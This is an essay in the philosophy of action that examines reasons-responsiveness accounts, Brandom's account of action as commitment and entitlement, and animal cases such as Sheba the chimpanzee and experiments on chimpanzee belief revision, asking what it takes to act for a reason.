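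Carl Ginet suggested considering the agent instead of the mechanism, and asking whether the agent, as she actually was at the time, would have recognised and acted on a suitable pattern of reasons. Jones passes this test because the Devil never interfered with him, and how he would have been after an interference doesn't matter. Fischer found the idea attractive but doubted that it would avoid the problem, since we would still have to say which changes leave us with "the agent as he actually was". McKenna has proposed that sameness of mechanism depends on how morally competent people would interpret one another's actions.

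McKenna's proposal fits the way we treat people. We have a rough sense of when someone is deliberating, following a habit or panicking, and we usually agree about when they shift from one to another. We have no such shared practice for an unfamiliar creature, and the verdict may change with the description we happen to choose.

### The man who would leave only in a fire

Fischer and Ravizza require so little reactivity because they believe reactivity is "all of a piece". If a mechanism can react to one reason to do otherwise, it can react to any such reason. On this view, the three situations in which the woman would stop vacuuming show that she can stop in the other thirteen too.

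Mele tested this claim with the case of Fred, whose agoraphobia is so severe that he has not left his house in ten years, whatever his family has offered him. He stays at home on the day of his daughter's wedding. If there had been a raging fire in the house, he would have gone out and attended, because he fears fires more than leaving. So there is a situation in which he would recognise a sufficient reason to leave and act on it. Fred therefore seems to be moderately responsive, but Mele doubts that he is morally responsible for missing the wedding.

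Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, answer that Fred is responsible but not necessarily blameworthy, and they are not inclined to blame him. They want to preserve a difference between Fred, whose urge to stay in is very strong, and someone whose urge is irresistible or whose brain another person controls. That difference exists, but it does not show that Fred could have reacted to the wedding, just as a man's ability to lift a suitcase does not show that he can lift a piano.

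Fischer later said he could accept a stronger reactivity condition, with "spheres of responsiveness" in which reacting only to the most extreme reasons would not be enough. He admitted that their borders would be hard to draw. McKenna suggests making the condition just strong enough to exclude cases like Fred's, but weaker than the receptivity condition. *Moral Responsibility and Motivational Mechanisms* argues for much stronger responsiveness than Fischer and Ravizza require, and *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath* (2015) uses psychopathy to argue that reactivity divides into at least two systems.

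The example of the woman with the vacuum cleaner suggests that reactivity also needs an intelligible pattern. If the three situations in which she would stop were a fire, a flood and a collapsing ceiling, she would be much like Fred. If they were a neighbour's migraine, a sleeping baby and an early phone call, we would conclude that she is able to stop and often doesn't bother. She would stop in three situations either way, so which reasons she would act on matters more than how many.

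Someone might defend the original condition by saying that the fire would trigger a different mechanism, such as panic, and that Fred's ordinary mechanism is therefore not responsive. This gives the right verdict, but without an independent way to tell mechanisms apart, we would be choosing the mechanism to fit the verdict.

Fred stays at home intentionally, whether or not he is responsible for doing so, and his reason is that going out terrifies him. Fischer and Ravizza do not hold the addict with an irresistible urge responsible for taking the drug, but he too acts intentionally and for reasons. He may find a dealer, haggle over the price and hide what he has bought, and he could tell us why he did each of these things. So a person can fail Fischer and Ravizza's test and still act for a reason.

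### Tracking a reason and treating it as one

Passing the test does not show that someone is acting for a reason either. Anscombe's man who idly draws circles on a napkin would stop if the waiter needed the napkin or if someone handed him a menu. The process that produces his drawing may be highly responsive to reasons, but he is drawing for no particular reason.

*Reasons Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* asks how facts about what an agent would do in other situations can be relevant to what she actually does. Using David Lewis's model of causal explanation, it answers that such facts give information about the causal history of her action. They show that she was not acting on an irresistible urge. But Fischer and Ravizza's conditions concern reasons to do something else, so they can be true of her even if there is no particular consideration in light of which she acted.

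A harder problem is to say what recognising a reason is. Rain is a reason to cover a café's tables, and an awning with a moisture sensor might cover them in every situation in which it rains and in no others. If recognising a reason means only detecting the fact that is a reason, the awning recognises this one and reacts to it. If it means seeing that the fact counts in favour of something, the awning neither recognises the reason nor reacts to it. Fischer and Ravizza can rely on the second meaning because they are asking about people, who we already know can recognise reasons in this sense. Anyone who wants to use responsiveness to test whether a thing acts for reasons has to say what this capacity consists in.

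Being moved by the right fact is not enough for responding to reasons, even for a person. *Rationality and Responding to Normative Reasons* (Safaei 2024) discusses Kant's shopkeeper, who charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty is good for business. The fairness of a price moves him to charge it and also makes charging it right, but he cares about fairness only as a means to profit and does not respond to it as the moral reason it is. The problem can also arise without such a motive. In a case of Paulina Sliwa's that Safaei describes, Jean gives a friend a lift to an important meeting simply to spare the friend embarrassment. This is what Jean has most reason to do, but if she would have done the same when she had a stronger reason to be elsewhere, it is partly luck that she got it right.

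### Acting for a reason as a competence

Errol Lord tries to exclude this kind of luck in *The Importance of Being Rational* (2018). On his view, a fact's being a reason must help explain why the person acted, and it does so when her action manifests her knowing how to use that fact as a reason. Susanne Mantel defends a related view in *Determined by Reasons* (2018), on which acting for a normative reason manifests a competence with three parts. The agent has to be good at noticing the relevant facts, being motivated by them in the direction they favour, and doing what she is motivated to do. Davidson's climber, whose hands went slack from horror, manifests no such competence in dropping the other man.

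Lord's know-how does not require the agent to believe that she has a reason. Safaei gives several grounds for leaving this belief out. Small children respond to reasons before they have the concept of a reason. If a scientist somehow prevented a woman from forming any belief about what she ought to do, she could still do it. And people can do something well while thinking they are doing it badly, as when a cook bakes a superb pie that she believes is dreadful.

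If children don't need the concept, it is hard to see why a cat would. A cat that has learned to stalk birds seems to have a competence of this kind. Competence accounts therefore tend to support Dretske, who thinks such a cat has reasons, over Korsgaard, who thinks it has none.

They do less to exclude the awning. The fact that rain is a reason to cover the tables helps explain why the awning unrolls, since that is why an engineer fitted the sensor. The competence seems to be the engineer's rather than the awning's, but saying so relies on Dretske's distinction between what an engineer has built into a thing and what the thing has learned, not on the idea of a competence.

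Another difference is that the awning can respond to rain in only one way. A waitress who sees the same rain may bring in the cushions, offer a customer an umbrella, or leave the tables uncovered because a gale would tear the awning. Safaei holds that a person's competence must include the ability to weigh a reason against the others present. This ability is a good sign that someone is treating a fact as a reason, but it comes in degrees. The engineer could add a wind sensor, then a calendar of private parties, and no single addition would obviously turn detecting rain into treating it as a reason. We can't use Lord's definition to draw the line, because it already includes the idea of using a fact as a reason. Brandom thinks we are wrong to look for the difference in reliable responses, however many we add.

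### Being rational and being an agent

According to some philosophers' theory of rationality, a person is rational to the extent that she responds correctly to her normative reasons. In Safaei's first example, Bernard asks for a gin and tonic and gets a glass of petrol that looks and smells just like one. The fact that the glass contains petrol is a strong reason not to drink it, but Bernard would not be irrational if he did. Defenders of the theory therefore count only the reasons that a person possesses. For Safaei, a person possesses a reason when she is aware of the relevant fact, is competent to respond to it, and is in a position to use that competence. A surgeon who has no equipment does not possess a reason to operate on someone having a heart attack.

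Safaei argues that even the restricted theory fails, using the example of Jane, whose emotions reliably lead her to do what is right, although she does not know this. A philosophy professor convinces her with clever arguments that nobody may ever break a promise. She later meets someone in urgent need, concludes that she ought to keep a promise instead of helping, and then helps anyway, reproaching herself for her weakness. Her help is a competent response to the person's need, and her belief is a reasonable response to the arguments she has heard. So neither is irrational according to the theory, although acting against one's own judgement is usually thought to be irrational.

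Jane is also a difficult case for Korsgaard, because the principle Jane endorses requires her to keep the promise. By Korsgaard's standard, her helping looks like something her feelings made her do. Yet we would naturally explain why she helped by giving her reason, which was that someone needed help.

The dispute about Jane's rationality does not affect whether she acts. A theory of rationality gives a standard for judging how well someone responds to reasons, and those who fall short of it are irrational. A criterion of agency has to identify what makes a thing subject to such a standard at all. Nobody calls the awning irrational when its sensor sticks, but the man who has a third drink against his better judgement may be irrational because he can respond to reasons and this time does not. If responsiveness is to serve as a criterion of agency, it should therefore require only the capacity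 to respond to reasons, regardless of how often or how well a thing uses it.

### Whether people mostly act for reasons

In *Acting for Reasons* (2024), Emma Borg argues that adult humans typically do what they do for the reasons they have, and allows that infants and some animals may do so as well. Many psychologists have come to doubt this because people's choices in experiments seem to depend on heuristics (mental shortcuts) and biases. Others claim that we usually understand one another through simpler, unconscious processes, without thinking about beliefs and desires.

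Interviewed by Mölder (2025) about her argument in *We Are Reasons-Responsive Creatures*, Borg distinguishes two things people might mean by a heuristic. The first is a habit that takes no account of reasons, and someone who relies on such a habit is not responding to reasons. The second is a rule of thumb for deciding on limited evidence. Someone with little time can be perfectly rational in looking at some of the evidence and making a good enough choice. Borg thinks using heuristics of this second kind is a way of responding to reasons, and that we can praise people for using good ones and criticise them for using bad ones.

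Borg's distinction is sound, but a single choice seldom shows which kind of heuristic produced it. A shopper who always picks the jam she recognises may be following a blind habit, or she may be relying on the sensible thought that familiar brands are usually safe. We would learn more by telling her that the manufacturer had recalled the jam and seeing whether she still chose it. Fischer and Ravizza's definitions suggest this kind of test, and experimenters can run versions of it. However, using limited evidence cannot be enough for responsiveness to reasons, since the awning also reacts to a very limited sort of evidence.

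Borg also says that to be an agent is to be able to respond appropriately to reasons. Her evidence about how people decide does not establish this, but her claim does not depend on that evidence, because we could have the capacity to respond to reasons even if most of our choices turned out to be blind habits. And if Frankfurt is right about the spider, some creatures act without this capacity. Responsiveness is therefore more promising as an account of acting for reasons than of acting at all.

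Borg's other main argument is that explaining people by their reasons works very well. She borrows an example from Jerry Fodor, in which someone phones to invite her to give a lecture, and she says that she will be on the three o'clock flight next Thursday. Both of them then turn up at the airport at the right time. If something goes wrong, the cause is more likely to be the airline or the traffic than a mistake in what they predicted about each other. This success is impressive, but it may not depend only on how well they predict each other. The lecturer has said that she will come, so if she stays at home, her host can ask her to explain herself as well as revise his prediction.

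## Brandom's account of action as commitment

A lecturer who tells her host she will be on the three o'clock flight and then stays at home owes the host an explanation, but a parrot that made the same sounds would not. According to Wanderer, in *Parrots*, the American philosopher Robert Brandom often introduces his view of mind and language with such a comparison. He asks what distinguishes a parrot that reliably says "Raawk, that's red" when it sees red things from a person who makes the same noise in the same circumstances.

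### The parrot and the reporter

According to Brandom, the person's remark differs from the parrot's because it has a place in reasoning. Someone who calls a scarf red has to accept that it is coloured and can't consistently call it green. She can also conclude from its being red that it will clash with her coat. For the parrot, nothing follows from "red" and nothing conflicts with it. Reliability can't be the difference, because the question assumes that the parrot gets the colours right as often as the person does. Reliable responses are also very common, since even iron responds to damp air by rusting.

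If we trained the parrot to say "coloured" after "red", and never to say "green" while looking at something red, Brandom would still see only a longer list of responses. His reason comes from Kant, whom he credits in *Action, Norms, and Practical Reasoning* (Brandom, 1998) with the idea that judgements and actions differ from the responses of merely natural creatures because we are responsible for them. If a person calls a green scarf red, others can ask what entitles her to say so, and she has to give a reason or back down.

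Dretske would object that a trained parrot can make mistakes too, since its training gives an inner state the function of indicating red. Brandom can grant this, because a state that misrepresents a scarf's color is not a claim the parrot has to answer for. In his view, the parrot has not said anything. He takes the thesis of artificial intelligence to be that a computer could in principle do what it takes to say something.

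### Commitment, entitlement and the score

A commitment, in Brandom's sense, is the status of being answerable for a claim or a course of action, and entitlement is the status of being justified in a commitment. A man who announces on the strength of his horoscope that it will rain has the commitment without the entitlement. Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, sets out three relations that Brandom uses to connect one commitment with another:

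- **Commitment-preserving:** anyone committed to the premises is thereby committed to the conclusion. Someone committed to a scarf's being red is committed to its being coloured.
- **Entitlement-preserving:** anyone entitled to the premises is entitled to the conclusion, though other information may count against it. A match's being dry entitles us to say that it will light if struck, but its being extremely cold points the other way.
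- **Incompatibility:** commitment to one claim rules out entitlement to the other, as with a scarf's being red all over and its being green all over.

Lacking an entitlement is different from being unable to have it. *The Normative/Agentive Correspondence* (Simonelli, 2020) gives the example of someone who hasn't counted the jelly beans in a jar, and so isn't entitled to say that their number is odd. If she then commits herself to the number being even, she also rules out being entitled to say that it is odd.

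A discursive commitment is one whose content stands in relations of these kinds, so people can ask for reasons for it and offer it as a reason for something else. Brandom describes conversation as scorekeeping, an idea that goes back to David Lewis, who compared conversation to a baseball game. For Brandom, the score records each participant's commitments and entitlements, and the significance of an utterance is how it changes the score.

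Suppose Ann and Ben are looking at a scarf in a shop. The table shows the score that Ben keeps for Ann.

| Move | Ann's commitments | Ann's entitlements |
|---|---|---|
| Ann says that the scarf is red | It is red, and so not green | Both, since she can see it and usually gets colours right |
| Ben says that the shop's lamps distort colours | Unchanged | Neither, until she gives a reason |
| Ann says that the label reads "scarlet" | It is red, it is not green, and the label reads "scarlet" | All three, since labels are usually accurate and scarlet is a shade of red |
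| Ben says that the label belongs to the scarf on the next hook | Unchanged | Only that the label reads "scarlet" |
| Ann takes back her claim that the scarf is red | Only that the label reads "scarlet" | Unchanged |

Ann is entitled to her opening remark without defending it, because Ben takes her to be a reliable judge of colour. If every claim needed a defence before anyone could accept it, the demand for reasons would never end. Ben's objection removes her entitlement but not her commitment, so she still has something to defend. When she takes back the claim, she also gives up its consequence that the scarf isn't green, so she could now call it green without contradicting herself.

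Nobody keeps an official score. If Ann thinks Ben has confused the two hooks, she will go on treating herself as entitled to call the scarf red, and their scores will differ. Ben's objections are also claims, so she could ask him how he knows about the lamps.

Brandom holds that to undertake a commitment is to do something that makes it appropriate for others to attribute it to you. People can therefore have commitments they haven't noticed. If Ann had also said that the scarf was exactly the colour of her green coat, she would be committed to its being both green and red, though she would never have accepted that it was both. Acknowledging a commitment means accepting it as one's own. A woman who waves to a friend at an auction may have committed herself to buying a wardrobe, but she hasn't acknowledged that commitment.

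### From perception to action

The commitments in the table are doxastic, meaning that they are commitments to claims. Brandom thinks there are also practical commitments, which are commitments to act. To acknowledge a doxastic commitment is to believe something, and to acknowledge a practical one is to intend something. He uses the two together to explain how a person gets from noticing rain to opening an umbrella:

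1. Rain falls on a woman, and she responds by acknowledging a commitment to the claim that it is raining.
2. She reasons from that claim to a practical commitment, which she acknowledges, to open her umbrella.
3. She responds to this acknowledgement by opening the umbrella.

In perception, the world leads a person to acknowledge a commitment, and in action, acknowledging a commitment leads her to change the world. Both depend on reliable dispositions. Someone who can recognise red things tends to accept that a thing is red when it is, and someone who can carry out her intentions tends to produce the movements that match them. Brandom concludes that a rational will is no more mysterious than the ability to notice red things.

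The acknowledgement need not come before the movement. When a woman decides at breakfast to buy an umbrella on the way home, she acknowledges a practical commitment hours before she fulfils it. But when she grabs a cup as it slides off the table, grabbing it may itself be her acknowledgement.

Brandom thinks we have to explain making and defending claims before we can explain practical reasoning. To intend to put a ball through a hoop, a person has to know what would have to be true for her to succeed. He also agrees with Anscombe and Davidson that every action is intentional under some description. So, like Davidson, he makes language a condition of acting, and by his criterion a cat stalking a bird does not act.

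He distinguishes three things that philosophers often run together:

- **Acting intentionally** is acknowledging a practical commitment, either in a performance or by producing one that corresponds to it.
- **Acting with reasons** is being entitled to that commitment.
- **Acting for reasons** is acting when proper reasoning has elicited the acknowledgement.

Anscombe's man who idly draws circles on a napkin acts intentionally but without reasons. Brandom therefore rejects Davidson's remark that anyone who acts with a certain intention acts for a reason. People can intend things without justification, just as they can believe things without justification.

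The woman who vacuums early in the morning acts with a reason, since her lack of time later entitles her to do it. She could defend herself by giving this reasoning, even if she had never thought it through. But if only the thought of annoying her neighbour led her to fetch the vacuum cleaner, she is not acting for the reason that she will be busy. Brandom agrees with Davidson that the reason for which she acts is a cause of her action.

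A person can act for no reason on a particular occasion only because she has the general capacity to act for reasons. Brandom holds that something counts as acknowledging a practical commitment only if reasoning could have elicited it, and that we credit the capacity to act for reasons only to those whose behaviour mostly makes sense. Anscombe said something similar about the answer "For no particular reason".

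Brandom presumably uses "proper reasoning" to mean reasoning that the agent considers proper, since he notes that we needn't think an agent's reasons are good ones. A gambler who bets on red because black has come up five times in a row reasons badly, but he surely bets for a reason. This reading is consistent with that, and we can still criticize his reasoning.

### The umbrella, the necktie and the gossip

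Where Davidson started from beliefs and desires, Brandom starts from beliefs and intentions, and he illustrates how reasoning can lead from the one to the other with examples like these:

- Only an open umbrella will keep me dry, so I shall open mine.
- I work in a bank and am leaving for work, so I shall put on a necktie.
- Passing on this gossip would hurt someone and do no good, so I shall keep it to myself.

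Brandom thinks that all three inferences are complete as they stand. A follower of Davidson would say that each leaves out a premise: that I want to stay dry, that bank employees have to wear neckties, or that it is wrong to harm people for no purpose. Brandom compares them to the inference from "Pittsburgh is west of Philadelphia" to "Philadelphia is east of Pittsburgh." That inference is good because of what "east" and "west" mean, so he sees no need to add a premise linking the two statements.

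The obvious objection is that rain would give me no reason to open an umbrella if I didn't want to stay dry. Brandom replies that all we really know is that the inference would fail if I had a contrary desire, such as Gene Kelly's desire to sing and dance in the rain. This would reveal a hidden premise only if good inferences stayed good whatever information we added to them. Outside mathematics and fundamental physics, they rarely do:

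1. If I strike this dry, well-made match, it will light.
2. If it is also in a very strong electromagnetic field, it won't.
3. If it is also inside a Faraday cage, which blocks such fields, it will.
4. If someone has also removed the oxygen from the room, it won't.

When someone expects a match to light, we don't normally suppose they first assumed that there is no electromagnetic field, and nobody could list everything that might interfere. Brandom thinks we use "other things being equal" to warn that new information may overturn the conclusion, not to stand for a list of unstated premises.

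A Lewis Carroll story that Simonelli discusses suggests another reason not to turn every step of reasoning into a premise. A tortoise accepts premises that entail a conclusion but refuses to accept the conclusion. The tortoise can also accept an added premise that the conclusion follows and still refuse the conclusion, so at some point a person has to draw the inference.

Brandom gives words such as "want", "must" and "ought" a different job. When I say "I want to stay dry", I am making explicit that I endorse a pattern of reasoning, much as "if it rains, the streets will be wet" makes explicit that I would infer the one from the other. The three examples belong to different patterns:

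- If someone accepts the umbrella inference for me, she should also accept that I have reason to stand under an awning or stay in the car when only that will keep me dry. In accepting all of these, she attributes to me a preference for staying dry.
- The necktie inference holds for anyone who works at the bank, whatever he wants. It may even hold for a man who doesn't yet know that he has got the job.
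- The gossip inference holds for everyone, whatever they want and whatever position they occupy.

Brandom thinks followers of Hume try to fit all reasons for acting into the umbrella pattern and followers of Kant try to fit them all into the gossip pattern, and he sees no reason to choose between the two patterns.

Brandom's argument about contrary desires doesn't quite deal with indifference. If a woman wants neither to stay dry nor to get wet, rain seems to give her no reason to open an umbrella, although she has no contrary desire to defeat the inference. Brandom can answer that we shouldn't accept the pattern of inference for her, since accepting it would attribute to her a preference she lacks. But then her preferences matter to whether she has a reason, as Davidson thought, even if they aren't among her premises. Brandom and Davidson disagree more over the necktie, because Brandom thinks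 the employee's job can give him a reason to wear one even if he has no desire to comply, whereas Davidson would require at least a sense of duty.

### Claims, promises and weakness of will

Brandom compares a commitment to act with a claim rather than with a promise to oneself. A promise gives another person the right to hold the speaker to it, but an intention is not a commitment to anyone in particular, and a person can change her mind at any time, essentially without penalty. Ann could similarly drop her claim about the scarf without asking Ben to release her.

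An intention has consequences for as long as it lasts. A woman who intends to catch the nine o'clock train is committed to leaving home in time, and she can't be entitled to intend to be in her kitchen at nine. Other people may infer from her conduct that she believes the train is running. If she decides not to travel, these consequences lapse.

The comparison with claims suits intentions better than completed actions. A man who intends to pass on some gossip can change his mind, but once he has passed it on, he can't cancel his responsibility by saying he no longer intends to. Others will still ask him to justify what he did.

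Brandom uses the difference between "should" and "shall" to explain weakness of will. To say that someone should do something is to attribute a practical commitment to her, whereas to say "I shall" is to acknowledge one. When the woman with the vacuum cleaner admits that she should stop but carries on, she attributes a commitment to herself, as she might to anyone else, without acknowledging it. Her admission doesn't make her stop, just as her neighbour's belief that she should stop doesn't.

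Brandom's account fits the case of Jane, who helped someone in need although she thought she should keep a promise instead. She acknowledged a commitment to help by helping, so Brandom can say that she acted intentionally against her judgement. Korsgaard, by contrast, had difficulty counting the action as Jane's own.

His explanation works less well for someone who sincerely says "I shall get up now" and stays in bed. Brandom requires only a reliable disposition to act on such acknowledgements, and reliable dispositions sometimes fail. But if she says it every morning and never gets up, we will begin to doubt that she is acknowledging anything. We seem to decide whether someone has really said "I shall", rather than "I should", partly by seeing what she does next.

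### Whether commitment is explained or presupposed

Since Brandom explains intentional action in terms of commitment, we need an independent grasp of what a commitment is. He says that commitment and entitlement correspond to obligation and permission. Laurier argues that this can't be right, because anyone who is obliged to do something is also permitted to do it, whereas a person can be committed without being entitled. A man who has said he will kill his neighbour is committed to killing him, but that seems to give him no reason to do it, at least in any ordinary sense of "reason".

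Laurier also doubts that relations between commitments are normative. On Brandom's account, nobody can be committed to the sky's being red without being committed to its not being blue. If having the first commitment without the second is impossible, there is nothing for a norm to forbid. A person can, however, irrationally accept that the sky is red while refusing to accept that it isn't blue. Laurier concludes that the relevant norms govern acts of acknowledging commitments. But these are intentional acts, and Brandom had hoped to explain intentional acts in terms of commitments.

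John MacFarlane makes a related charge of circularity. Brandom says that to be committed to a claim is to be committed to showing, if challenged, that one is entitled to that commitment, so the explanation uses the word it was supposed to explain. Simonelli replies that a speaker has to justify a move in the conversation, such as saying that the scarf is red, and not a further commitment. This removes one circle, but it still explains being committed to a claim as being committed to do something, so we must already understand the more general idea of commitment.

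Brandom treats commitment and entitlement as basic notions and explains them by describing how people use them. In the simplest case, members of a community treat a performance as incorrect by punishing it, for example by beating the offender with sticks. Members of more developed communities ask for reasons and update their record of what each person is committed and entitled to. People can use a basic notion without defining it, so Ben needs no definition of commitment to know what Ann has to defend.

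The notion is harder to apply when a performance is supposed to be its own acknowledgement. Suppose the woman opens her umbrella without a word. To decide whether she has acknowledged a practical commitment or had a spasm, we would normally ask whether she opened it intentionally, which is what the account was meant to explain. Brandom's best reply is that we also look at what else she does and says, and at whether she would defend opening the umbrella if someone objected. That makes his account a description of how several notions fit together, and less plausible as a way of deciding from scratch whether something acts.

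Other critics complain that Brandom looks at thought only from the outside. He explains undertaking a commitment by saying when others may attribute it, but a person making up her mind is asking what is true or what to do, not what commitments others would attribute to her. Simonelli thinks this leaves out the first-person perspective and proposes adding what a thinker is able or compelled to judge. Someone may unknowingly commit herself to a contradiction, but she can't knowingly judge both sides of it to be true.

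Brandom's treatment of weakness of will gives these critics some support. The woman who admits that she should stop vacuuming has attributed the commitment to herself but hasn't acknowledged it. So acknowledging a commitment must be more than attributing it to oneself. Brandom says an acknowledgement has a different causal effect, but an effect on her movements doesn't seem to capture what it is like for her to decide.

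### Attitudes between the rule and the movement

Brandom gives a regress argument against explaining all correct behaviour by explicit rules. People can apply a rule correctly or incorrectly, so if correctness always came from a rule, they would need a second rule for applying the first, and so on without end. He concludes that explicit rules depend on practices in which people treat some performances as correct without consulting any rule. He also argues that a norm cannot simply be what people regularly do, because any record of past behaviour fits many different patterns. If a pupil has written 2, 4, 6, 8, the series fits the rule "add two", but it also fits countless other rules that diverge from it later.

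In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom begins from Kant's remark that everything in nature works according to laws, while only a rational being can act according to the idea of laws. He takes this to mean that a rule affects us only through our acknowledging it. He connects this acknowledgement to our movements by a reliable disposition rather than another rule, so he can avoid restarting the regress. If the bank employee puts on a necktie because he acknowledges the rule about neckties, he does not also have to acknowledge a rule requiring him to act on what he acknowledges.

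Stout, in *Being subject to the rule to do what the rules tell you*, objects that if reason is involved only in producing the acknowledgement, then the part of the process in which the employee puts on his necktie is a mere causal response. Action should be a way of changing the world rationally, but on this account the rational part is over before anything in the world has changed. Brandom could reply that acting on an attitude is itself a rational process, but then the presence of the attitude no longer explains what makes the process rational, and he still has to explain it.

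Stout proposes that a rational agent is subject to a second-order rule to do whatever the other rules require. Iron is sensitive to damp but not to the law that iron rusts in damp air, whereas a law-abiding person is sensitive to the law itself, so her behaviour changes when the law does. For Stout, we may attribute respect for the law to her because of this sensitivity, and her respect is not a separate cause between the law and her behaviour. He thinks Brandom could accept this and still argue that the rules exist only in a social practice.

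On this proposal, reason stays involved until the employee has put on his necktie. But suppose the bank drops the requirement and he misses the announcement. He will keep wearing a necktie, and since the rule no longer exists, we explain this by what he takes the rule to be. Such cases made it tempting to put an attitude between the rule and the movement. Stout can say that someone who is sensitive to rules may still fail to detect a change in them, but it is hard to describe the employee's mistake without mentioning what he thinks.

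### Deviant causes again

Because an acknowledgement causes a movement, the causal connection might go wrong, as it did for Davidson's climber, whose hands went slack from horror. Brandom can easily handle the original case because the climber never decided to let go and so acknowledged no practical commitment.

Keil's variation is harder to answer because the climber does decide to let go, and the decision unnerves him. He acknowledges a commitment, and his hands do what he was committed to doing. Brandom can point out that an action has to come from a reliable disposition to produce movements that match the commitments the agent acknowledges, and that no such disposition produced this climber's movement.

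This is close to the causalists' sensitivity condition, and it faces the same difficulty with Peacocke's case, in which a neurophysiologist makes a man's body move exactly as the man intends. Brandom would have to explain why such a reliable link between acknowledgement and movement is not the man's own disposition.

His comparison with perception makes the problem seem less specific to action. Suppose a red lamp flashes so brightly that a man falls over and bangs his head, and the blow makes him see red. The lamp has caused him to say, truly, that there is something red in front of him, but he hasn't seen its colour. Here too it is hard to say what the right causal route would be, yet few people conclude that seeing has nothing to do with causes. The comparison doesn't solve the problem for causal accounts of action.

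Brandom's definition of acting for reasons includes a further causal step, since proper reasoning has to elicit the acknowledgement. Schroeder's cyclist could make a good inference from his summer plans to buying a bicycle, but he bought it out of sympathy for the shop. Brandom will say that the inference did not elicit the decision. We can't check this just by looking for the inference among the man's thoughts, because people often act for reasons they haven't rehearsed. We would need the causalists' test of what he would have done in other circumstances, and that test doesn't use the idea of commitment.

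Swindal (2013) argues in *Norms and Causes* that Brandom leaves out causal conditions that his normative account needs to make sense. Swindal's remedy is agent causation, the view that agents themselves cause their actions. Brandom does include causes in both perception and action, but they are dispositions in a person rather than the person herself. He could reply that his account includes the person as the one who is committed. In Velleman's story of the quarrel, the friend could ask the man to justify his sharp replies even though the man hadn't noticed the resolve behind them. This makes the man answerable for the quarrel, but it doesn't explain why he felt that his resentment had spoken for him.

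## Animals and organisations as test cases

Brandom's account fits people well, because people both act and answer for what they do. A cat seems to act but cannot give reasons. A law court publishes its reasons and has to stand by them, but it has no brain, and the people who staff it appear to do all its work. If only things that can take on commitments act, the court is a better candidate for agency than the cat, though most of us would probably have ranked them the other way round.

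### Islands of practical rationality

In *Animal action in the space of reasons* (2003), the philosopher Susan Hurley argued that an animal can have reasons for acting in one context without being able to use the same information in another. She called such contexts "islands of practical rationality". A monkey might work out that A outranks C after seeing A dominate B and B dominate C, yet be unable to make the same kind of inference about which tree has the most fruit. Hurley agreed that people's concepts carry over from one subject to another, but denied that acting for a reason requires such concepts.

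She thought it requires two other things. The animal's behaviour must depend on its goals and perceptions together, so that one goal can lead to different movements and one movement can serve different goals. The animal must also be able to make mistakes.

Rats meet the requirement about goals and perceptions unevenly. Hurley's *Making sense of animals* describes rats that keep running to the place where food usually arrives, even when doing so stops the food from coming. Rats that have learned to press a lever for food, however, press less once pressing no longer works. Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson concluded that the pressing is intentional and the running is not. But the pressing responds slowly to a change in what the rats want. If experimenters make sugar nauseating, rats at once become less keen to approach it, but they press as much as before until they encounter the sugar again.

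It is harder to show that an animal can make mistakes. A thermostat varies its output to reach one temperature, but nothing in how it works makes its behaviour a failure to reach 20 degrees rather than a success in reaching some other temperature. Hurley thought an animal could make mistakes because its control over its behaviour is more complex and because evolution has given that behaviour a function. She admitted that she had no conclusive argument for this. She also pointed out that the same difficulty arises for speakers, since whatever a person has done so far fits many different rules, like the pupil's series in Brandom's argument.

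That reply is fair, but it makes the difference between the thermostat and the rat smaller than Hurley might have liked. An engineer gave the thermostat a function, so it too can go wrong, and only its simplicity keeps it from having reasons. Anyone who finds this unsatisfying will want to add Dretske's learning requirement.

Hurley's best-known example is Sheba, a chimpanzee whom Sarah Boysen trained to use numerals. When Sheba pointed to one of two dishes of sweets, that dish went to another chimpanzee and she got the other. She kept making the mistake of pointing to the dish with more sweets. When Boysen replaced the sweets with numerals, Sheba immediately began choosing the smaller number, but when the sweets came back she went back to choosing the dish with more.

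Perhaps Sheba understood the rule all along but couldn't stop herself reaching for the larger pile. In a later version of the experiment, Boysen's group offered five chimpanzees a choice between a dish of sweets and a numeral. Real sweets should have been especially tempting beside a numeral, yet three of the five did as well as they had with two numerals. Hurley took this to suggest that the symbols made a reason available to the chimpanzees, though she did not rest her argument on the result.

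People also reason well in some contexts and badly in others. Peter Wason showed people four cards reading D, F, 3 and 7, and asked which they should turn over to test the rule that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, and at least nine people in ten get it wrong. They do much better when the rule says that anyone who takes a benefit must meet a requirement, although the logic is the same. So failing to carry an inference into a new context can't by itself show that a creature lacks reasons. Brandom could answer that people, unlike Sheba, can have their mistake explained to them and will then accept that they should have turned over the 7.

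In *Charting control-space*, Sterelny agrees with Hurley that there is a wide range of cases between habit and human intention, but doubts that everyday psychological terms are the right ones for describing them. If he is right, the best answer to whether a rat presses a lever for a reason may be a description of which changes make the rat stop.

### Facts an animal can act on

Hans-Johann Glock argues in *Agency, Intelligence and Reasons in Animals* (2019) that higher animals act intentionally and for reasons. He relies partly on the distinction between acting for a reason and reflecting on it. Like Dancy, he also rejects Davidson's view that reasons are states of mind and takes them to be facts, such as the fact that it is raining. An animal can act in light of such a fact without thinking about its own mind.

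Keil, in *Beyond Assimilationism and Differentialism*, replies that Glock has gained less than he thinks. Glock says that agents act in the light of the facts "as A sees them", and he has to say this because an agent can't act on a fact it hasn't noticed. But Keil thinks that including the agent's view of the facts largely removes the difference from Davidson's theory. He adds that reasons are answers to "Why?", a question that animals neither ask nor answer.

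Keil is right that reclassifying reasons as facts can't settle whether a cat has reasons, since the cat must still take in the fact that there is a bird. But it doesn't follow that taking this in requires belief in Davidson's demanding sense, which presupposes language. Keil's remark about "Why?" is weaker, because we can ask that question about the cat and answer it correctly, as Anscombe did. Whether the cat must be able to answer for itself is the point on which Keil and Glock disagree.

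### Chimpanzees that change their minds

Glock's case depends on animals adjusting what they do to changing circumstances, and experiments can show how finely they adjust. Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, asked whether chimpanzees weigh conflicting signs of where food is. Projeto GAP's *Chimpanzees change their minds based on evidence, demonstrating, like us, rational thinking* (2025) describes the procedure of their first experiment:

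1. A chimpanzee heard something rattle in one of two boxes, which is weak evidence of food, and chose a box.
2. It then saw into the other box through a glass pane, which is strong evidence, and chose again.
3. On other trials the strong evidence came before the weak.
4. On filler trials the chimpanzee received one piece of evidence and made only one choice, so it could never tell in advance whether its first choice would count.

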